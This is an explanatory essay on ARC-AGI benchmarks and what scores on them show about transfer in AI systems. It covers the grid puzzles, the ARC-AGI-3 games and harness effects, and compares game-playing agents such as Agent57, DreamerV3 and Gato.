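A test of fluid ability for machines needs problems that neither the machine nor its programmers can practise. Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, as such a test in 2019. Its puzzles look a little like Raven's matrices, but each follows its own rule, so a solver cannot simply reuse the method that solved the previous one. Language models scored near zero on them for years. In December 2026 the best contest entry scored 91.25% on a harder version. How much of that rise reflects better transfer depends on how the solvers acquired their ability.

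### One puzzle, step by step

Each puzzle consists of a few worked examples, usually about three, and a test. A worked example is a pair of grids, an input and its output, while the test has only the input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to produce the missing output with every cell correct, and gets two attempts. Here is an invented puzzle with small grids, in which letters stand for colours and dots for black:

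```
        Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input   . . . . .     G . . . .     . Y Y Y .
        . R R . .     . . . . .     . Y . Y .
        . R R . .     . . B . .     . . . . .
        . . . . Y     . . B . .     . . . . .
        . . . . .     . . B B .     . R R . .

Output  . . . . .     . . . . .
        . Y Y . .     . . . . .
        . Y Y . .     . . G . .         ?
        . . . . .     . . G . .
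        . . . . .     . . G G .
```

In both examples, a large shape takes the colour of a single cell, and the single cell disappears. A solver might guess from the first example that red turns yellow, but the second rules this out because blue turns green. The test has no single cell, only a yellow shape of five cells and a red one of two. The solver therefore has to loosen the rule so that the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which disappears. The answer is the five-cell shape in red on a black grid.

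This reasoning assumes that touching cells of one colour form an object and that objects have sizes. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call such ideas core knowledge, which also includes basic topology and simple arithmetic. Children in all cultures typically acquire this knowledge before age four, and the puzzles require no language or facts about the world. Chollet wanted people and machines to have the same priors, but developers can build more into their systems.

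### Who has seen the puzzles

ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the contests, divides the puzzles into sets according to who may see them. It lists 1,000 public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from March 2025. Another 120 are semi-private, and the foundation uses them for its running leaderboard and to test commercial models. Scores on the last 120, which are private, decide the contest.

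Contestants submit code, which in 2025 ran on four graphics processors without an internet connection. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a time limit of 12 hours for all 240 hidden puzzles, or an average of three minutes each. A person typically spends 2.3 minutes on an attempt.

A private ARC puzzle is a new task for both the system and its developers, but the domain is familiar to them because the grids, colours and core knowledge have stayed the same since 2019.

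The human scores listed for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the 98% for ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score on its 100 private puzzles, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. Crowd-workers averaged 76% and 64% on two public sets of ARC-AGI-1. The average on ARC-AGI-2 is 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, so the contest's target of 85% is well above what a typical untrained person achieves.

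### From hand-written programs to o3

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts that the winners solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. They wrote a library of basic grid operations and a program that tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into its output. Most solvers worked this way for the next three years.

The method becomes too slow as rules get longer. With 100 operations there are a million chains of three, and a computer testing 10,000 a second can test them all in under two minutes. There are a trillion chains of six, which would take the same computer more than three years.

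Language models did even worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Over those years the models became far better at programming, school mathematics and much else, so whatever drove those gains did little to help with unfamiliar rules.

The 2024 contest brought a technique that did help, called test-time training. An ordinary neural network stops learning when its training ends. With test-time training, it keeps adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using the worked examples of the puzzle it is trying to solve. Three examples are very few, but developers can make more by rotating every grid in a puzzle by the same quarter turn or swapping two colours throughout. Each change produces another valid puzzle. Eight rotations and reflections, combined with every rearrangement of the nine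 colours other than black, make about 2.9 million versions of one puzzle.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) credits Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman with the first use of the technique that the organizers had seen, in 2023. It reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. The top entry was closed, and the best open one scored 53.5%. On a separate leaderboard, which allowed large commercial models and a thousand times the computing budget, scores rose only about as fast.

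OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, outscored all of these in December 2024. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to novel tasks and denied that brute force alone explained it.

o3 was expensive to run, though. Willison notes that the cheaper version cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. At the same price for computing, the high-compute version would have cost about $2,900 a puzzle, and the foundation later raised its estimate roughly tenfold. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, the high-compute version needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to reach its best score.

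OpenAI had trained this o3 on the public training puzzles, as the rules allow. On the 400 public puzzles the two versions scored 82.8% and 91.5%, 7 and 4 points higher than on the hidden ones. The gap could come from exposure to the public puzzles or from those puzzles being easier, but it is too small for memorized answers to explain most of the result.

### A harder set and the refinement loop

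ARC-AGI-2 leaves out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says that reasoning models could reliably find a rule that applied to the whole grid but struggled when several rules interacted or when the context determined how a rule applied. The invented puzzle would be closer to these harder ones if the larger shape also turned upside down whenever it touched an edge.

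OpenAI's public release of o3 scored 3.0% on the new puzzles at medium effort. At high effort it failed to respond or ran out of time on most of them. The drop from 75.7% is partly due to a change of model, since the o3 tested in December was a different one.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium effort, 2025 | 3.0% | |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24.03% | $0.20 |
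| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | $31 |
| Fields Model, winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% | |

Only the two contest winners' scores come from the private set. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, started with a small language model of 4 billion parameters. The team generated many synthetic puzzles, trained the model on them, and added test-time training.

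Poetiq, an AI company, used a refinement loop, in which its system proposes a solution, checks it, and uses the result to propose a better one. ARC suits this method because every puzzle includes a few solved examples. For instance, the guess that red turns yellow fails on the second example, so a program can reject it without seeing the test answer. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* says that Poetiq's system writes code, runs it, fixes the errors and combines several independent runs. The loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, at 38 times the cost.

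Among the other refinement loops, one 2025 entry to the contest's paper track evolves its solutions in plain English, and another evolves them in Python while building a library of useful pieces. Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training as a refinement loop, one that refines the network's weights, and they see refinement in the reasoning of commercial models. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons longer, used 138,000.

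In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching 85% on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still needed new ideas. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) announced that this would be the puzzles' last year in an official contest. Four teams passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% in the results released on 4 December. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the score came from the hidden puzzles. Entries had to run offline within the contest's computing limits, so the winners made progress on efficiency as well as accuracy.

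### Where the solvers get their ability

The 2020 winner got its ability from the people who chose and wrote its grid operations. Unlike ANALOGY's developer in the 1960s, these people had not solved the test puzzles themselves. The program found new combinations of their operations, but it could not solve a puzzle that needed an operation missing from its library.

AlexNot is a newer system in this tradition. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built it without any neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses the worked examples. In general terms, for a program $p$ and examples $D$, it minimizes

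$$L(p) + L(D \mid p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the program and $L(D \mid p)$ is the length of the corrections it needs. Writing out both example outputs of the invented puzzle cell by cell takes about 166 bits. "The larger shape takes the colour of the smaller" is much shorter, provided that the programming language already has terms for shape, size and colour. AlexNot's pattern-matchers, which look for core-knowledge ideas, supply that kind of knowledge.

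AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. Case and Danger compare this score with the top three private scores of 2025, but those came from a different set of puzzles. When they combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03%, which suggests that the two systems fail on partly different puzzles, though NVARC's score may not come from the same puzzles as the leaderboard score.

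NVARC got much of its ability from synthetic puzzles. This weakens its score as evidence of transfer, since Chollet's conditions for a good test include that developers should not be able to generate training data for it at will. Each private rule was new to the team, but anyone who generates enough puzzles from the same core-knowledge ideas will probably produce some rules very like the private ones. Training on rotated and recoloured puzzles also relies on human knowledge about which changes leave a grid puzzle valid.

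Commercial models start with knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from a huge collection of text. According to Chollet and colleagues, refinement at test time adds ability only by building on that knowledge.

The clearest case of learning at test time is CompressARC, which starts from random weights and has only 76,000 parameters. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu use it to test whether compression alone can produce intelligent behaviour. CompressARC trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, by finding a compact description of it, and then answers that puzzle. It sees no other puzzles, so its only prior knowledge is what Liao and Gu designed into the network's structure. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The 2020 winner, which used a hand-written library, solved about the same share of the private set.

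Other small networks learn from more puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and revises a draft answer in up to 16 rounds. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from the training puzzles and from the evaluation puzzles with their test answers hidden. Vakde says every concept needed for the evaluation set also appears in the training set.

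| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | 45% | 8% |
| People, average | 64% | 60% |

The networks lost at least four fifths of their score from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, while people's average hardly changed. This suggests that the networks' skill does not transfer far, even among grid puzzles. But ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two testers had solved, and it excludes those that brute force could solve. This selection tends to keep the human average high and lower machine scores.

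The small networks are also the best argument against reading an ARC score as a measure of general intelligence. TRM cannot process language, yet it scored nine times as high on ARC-AGI-1 as GPT-4o, which could write essays and programs in many languages. In 2026 another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, higher than Gemini 3 Pro had scored a year earlier without a refinement loop. It is much more likely that these networks have become good at ARC puzzles than that they handle unfamiliar domains better than large language models, as their scores would imply if the puzzles measured transfer in general.

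### Have the models absorbed ARC?

The first reason to treat ARC as a test of transfer is that its puzzles are hidden. This keeps exact answers out of training data, at least for the private set, and a stored answer doesn't help with a rule that nobody has used before. The low scores of GPT-4o and the released o3 show that ARC can detect a weakness that other benchmarks missed, and a leaked or familiar test would have missed it too.

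But the puzzles have kept one format since 2019, and thousands of teams have studied it. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as arrays of whole numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", which are the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model.

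Knowing the colour scheme barely helps a model solve a puzzle, but it is evidence of how much ARC material the model saw in training. Ordinary overfitting means memorizing the training examples and then failing on new ones. In what the researchers call knowledge-dependent overfitting, the model does well on the new puzzles too, because the public and private sets are so alike that extensive training on the first prepares it for the second. The researchers could not tell whether this was deliberate or how many points it added. Training Olmo 3 on reworded MuSR puzzles helped it only with MuSR. The same could be true of ARC, but nobody has measured it.

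The gains are real despite this effect. Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to tasks some distance from what they know. They say that how far the models can adapt depends on how well the training data cover the domain. They argue that people are not limited in this way, though Henrich's case for the importance of accumulated culture suggests that the contrast is smaller than they claim.

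### What a score licenses

A high score on the private puzzles from an offline entry is good evidence that the system can work out unfamiliar rules about shapes and colours on a grid from a handful of examples. The same score is weaker evidence for a commercial model, because outsiders cannot rule out that it had already seen the puzzles. In either case, the score does not support a forecast of how the system would do at cookery, organic chemistry or even puzzles in another format.

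A system that scores 91.25% beats the average person by about 31 points, but unlike the system, the average person had not practised on a thousand similar puzzles. To say which learns more efficiently, we would have to account for how much each had prepared, as Chollet's formula tries to do.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, but they depend on the model's settings, its budget and the software around it as well as on the model itself. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone and 54% inside Poetiq's software loop. Low scores also reflect how the test's makers chose the puzzles. A test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI can show whether there are gaps between the two, but it gives a poor estimate of how common those gaps are.

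A system that solves grid puzzles would show transfer between domains only if it also succeeded, without changes, at a different kind of task. Case and Danger made a start with AlexNot-ODE, a separate version of their system that recovers differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data. It is evidence that their method is general, but they did part of the adapting to the new domain themselves. Chollet and colleagues likewise describe the refinement loops they had seen by January 2026 as specific to one domain.

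Even an unchanged system might do worse outside ARC because the puzzles provide unusual help. Chollet and colleagues say that current AI can reliably automate a kind of task if its training covers the necessary knowledge and the task provides a signal that a program can check. The worked examples in each puzzle provide such a signal. A chemist with a new compound rarely starts with three correct solutions to the same problem. ARC-AGI-3, launched by the foundation in March 2026, replaces the worked examples with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

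## What do the ARC games without instructions show about transfer?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come with no rules, instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and then sees what changed. Nothing moves until she acts again. In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that she wins by recreating a pattern at the top left of the screen.

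The player has no worked examples, so she has to look for evidence, decide what to aim for and plan her moves. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation wanted each game to be new to every player. *ARC-AGI-3*, its technical report, describes games that rely only on core knowledge, without letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, a test that resembles the argument from compression. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than practice on the public grid puzzles did.

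### Counting moves

Chollet had suggested comparing systems by the experience they need to reach a set level of skill. The games measure experience in moves. If people need $h_l$ actions to finish level $l$ the first time they play and the agent needs $a_l$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent finishes the first $k$, its score for the game is

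$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The final score is the average over all games. The first term in the brackets prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being unusually quick on the early ones. (The technical report says that a level can earn at most 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio and so allows 132%.)

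Here is an invented agent in a game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | Unfinished after 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The agent scores 3.42 / 15, or 22.8%. Its game ends on level 4 because the foundation stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as a human. Finishing level 4 at that pace would have earned only 4% for the level and raised the game's score by about one percentage point.

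Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes wasted moves. An agent that finishes every level in twice the human number of moves scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. An agent can therefore understand the games but score low because it explores them inefficiently.

The human baseline is fairly demanding. Ten members of the public tried each game once, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who completed it, such as the third best of five. ARC Prize (2026) launched the games in March with the line that humans score 100%, which meant that people can finish every game, not that a typical person does. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

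The score also measures efficiency only by the number of moves. Human testers had at most 30 minutes for a game, but a model can reason between moves for as long as its budget allows without losing points. Chollet's formula would give less credit to a system that starts with more relevant knowledge, but this score does not.

### Three ways to fail

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize went through 160 replays of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to find out why they scored so low, and *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common patterns.

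Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a rule for the whole game. By its sixth step in cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen the bucket rotate and the paint come out, but it never concluded that it should turn the bucket the right way and then dip it.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout. Knowledge of other games made the models perform worse, because they used their moves to test rules from those games.

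Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking the targets, failing to transfer what it should have learned from the first level.

### From 8 percent to 100 percent

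GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), finished five public games that no model had beaten before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, just over five months after the launch.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software around a model that gives it inputs, memory and tools during a test. Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

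Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected an AI that could finish the games to need many more moves than people, as brute-force programs do. The 99.9% run was expensive, at $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

By December, three companies had models near the top of the scale. The higher scores in the last three rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal reports the standard scores.

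| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by two with the providers' settings. Contest entries, which can run offline, score lower. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

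### What the standard harness leaves out

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

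The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. People need around 50 actions for some levels, so the start of a level could be dropped before a model finished it.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between turns, and the other summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

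The foundation says its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, both to make comparisons between companies fair and because a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The system prompt contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

But the human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, while a model with the standard harness kept only what it had written down. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but writing good notes is a different skill from learning an unfamiliar game.

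Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort support OpenAI's side. With the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to none. Extra reasoning made little difference once the model could keep its understanding between turns instead of having to reconstruct it each time. The 99.9% is therefore the more informative score for judging whether Astra can learn new games.

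Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to any customer. He conceded that different settings make companies harder to compare, but considered this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

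### Where the generality lies

Scores from harnesses made for the games are harder to interpret, because part of the ability may belong to the people who wrote the harnesses. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run code to search its own record of the game. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

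The 97.1% shows that Opus 4.6 could already read the screen and control the game, and lacked only a way of using what it had seen. The 0% shows that the model and harness together did not generalize even across games in one format. The foundation concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the researchers had worked from. The harness transferred to one new game and failed completely on another, so its transfer was real but unreliable.

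Other teams got much higher totals. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% with two Claude models. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and credits the system's design as well as the model.

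Schema's scores are weak evidence of transfer because they come from the public games. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean. Schema doesn't replay human moves, but its makers reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. They could not choose reruns as freely on unseen games.

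GPT-6 Astra can do some of this work itself. In a harness from the foundation that let it run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would move. Unlike the workshop robot with its hive and dam programs, Astra made the specialized programs it needed, so the generality here lies in the part of the system that makes them.

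That part can move from the harness into the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before it answers, began as a technique outside users applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built step-by-step reasoning into its o1 model. It therefore makes little sense to ask how general a model is apart from all the software around it. A more useful question, following Chollet's rule, is whether anybody wrote any part of the system for these games.

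### New games in a known genre

Training can also prepare the model for the games. By the summer of 2026 every developer knew the format and could generate similar games to train on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, though this does not show that Anthropic trained it on such games.

Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognized them from the opening screen using prior knowledge. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

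Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the conventional puzzle may not test novelty, and that a single bad game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less. Opus 5 most likely gained some general ability and a larger amount of skill specific to games like ARC's.

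The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the games of ARC-AGI-3 share coloured grids and core knowledge, but the foundation's results show that a model can do very well on the puzzles and very badly on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.4% on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored nearly as well on the puzzles, with 81.7%, but got 2.6% on the games. The table gives a single score per model, so different harnesses may explain part of the gap.

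A high score on the hidden games shows that the leading models can learn new tasks as quickly as people do within one domain of short, turn-based grid games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. This shows more transfer than the grid puzzles did, because the models had to find their own evidence and their own goal, but it doesn't show that they can succeed in a domain nobody had prepared them for.

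### Does replacing a solved test move the goal?

In the spring, the foundation presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would warn of the arrival of AGI. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. After scores rose rapidly, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but said it was not AGI, and began working on another test.

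The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this does not move the goal. It counts a system as AGI if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A single fair test can therefore show that a system falls short, but passing it shows only that this particular gap has closed. The games have also lost much of their novelty, as those of General Video Game AI did, so the foundation needs a new test to keep measuring transfer.

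The critics are right about a different risk, which is that these tests can understate transfer. The foundation says its purpose is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so it looks for tasks that people can do and machines cannot. As long as any such task exists, a determined search will probably find it, and models will start near zero on the next test. An AI that matched people on 99% of new tasks could fail every version. A fairer check would have outsiders write new tasks following fixed rules, without regard to which tasks current models fail, and test models finished before the tasks were written. If those first scores were consistently high, the case for general transfer would be strong, whatever gaps remained.

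Whether ARC-AGI-4 moves the goal also depends on how well people do on it. The test, which Faisal says the foundation plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, will concern the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary people can do these tasks at a first sitting, as they could with the games, the foundation will still be measuring machines against the same human ability to handle something unfamiliar. If only unusually inventive people can do them, the foundation will have raised the standard from what most people can learn to what a few can discover.

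## How do agents trained on many games and robot tasks fare under each notion?

Researchers have long used video games and robots to build systems they call general, but the word can describe either a learning algorithm or the agent it trains. An algorithm can be general because it learns any of fifty games well from scratch, even if each agent it trains can play only one.

### One algorithm, 57 players

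DeepMind's Agent57 is a general algorithm of this kind. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent, meaning a neural network that learns from rewards, to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a collection for the Atari 2600 console. It used the same learning procedure throughout but trained on each game separately, which produced 57 agents that could each play one game. A router that picked the right agent for each game would have breadth across the whole collection without any transfer to new games.

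Agent57 adjusts itself to each game. In Skiing, the player learns the time penalty for missed gates only at the end, so the agent has to connect the final score to moves it made long before. An earlier agent, R2D2, beat the human score on Skiing when the researchers made it give more weight to distant rewards, but the same setting made it unstable on other games. Agent57 has a controller that chooses among 32 combinations of how much to explore and how much weight to give distant rewards, and favours those that earn the most in the current game.

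This made the algorithm more general, but only across games that its developers already knew. They tested their improvements on ten especially hard games from the same 57. Agent57 also needed a lot of training. It passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME, a later agent than Agent57, scored 41,049 on the game Alien after 200 million frames. Agent57 scored 3,094 after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. Agent57 reached the higher skill, but MEME learned faster, which Chollet's measure would reward.

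DreamerV3 applies one algorithm to much more varied tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; later version in *Nature*, 2025) tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight collections, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, then improves its behaviour by practising inside that model. With one set of settings, it did better than algorithms that experts had tuned for particular collections.

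A single set of settings is difficult because some tasks involve numbers in single digits and others numbers in the thousands. Dreamer compresses large values with the function

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1),$$

which turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. It uses a similar scale to predict rewards, so the same settings can work for both kinds of task.

Dreamer was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Hafner and colleagues did not adjust it for the game, so this is some evidence that the algorithm transfers. But it learned each task separately, and they left a single world model for several domains to future work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes as a goal a single agent that reuses its knowledge across tasks and environments.

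In the transfer formula, $M$ can stand for the algorithm or for one of its trained networks. The algorithm may score very well in a new game if $n$ is billions of frames. A network trained only on Skiing has no useful experience of Pong, so with $n = 0$ it would probably score close to random play there.

### Mean, median and worst game

Breadth across 57 games also depends on how researchers combine the scores. They usually put each game on a common scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human benchmark:

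$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The table compares Agent57 with MuZero, another DeepMind agent.

| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean, with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 116.7% | 0.03% |
| Games above the human benchmark | 57 | 51 |

MuZero has the higher mean and median. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean. But it did no better than random play on Venture, and its 5th-percentile score, roughly that of its third-worst game, is also close to zero.

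Games where an agent can far exceed the human benchmark can raise the mean most. On Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human benchmark is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so a perfect run has a human-normalised score of only 108%. Learning to play Skiing perfectly would add less than two percentage points to an agent's mean, while a small improvement on Beam Rider could add far more. How badly an agent fails at a game doesn't affect the median, as long as that game stays in the bottom half of its scores.

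Capping each game at 100% of the human score fixes this. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prefer the capped average as a measure of general performance, although they accept that MuZero's higher uncapped average shows how much Agent57's could improve. The choice between capped and uncapped averages depends on whether a very high score in one game can make up for failure in another. If the claim is that an algorithm can learn any game in the collection, a high score usually can't make up for a failure, and the worst scores matter most.

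### One network, 604 tasks

Gato, also from DeepMind, is a single network with 1.2 billion parameters. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks. They converted text, images, button presses and robot movements into one kind of sequence, and Gato learned to predict what came next, much as a language model does. In games and simulated robot tasks, it learned mostly by imitating specialist agents.

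Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. This supports the argument that a system has less capacity for each task as it takes on more. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might do better, because they kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

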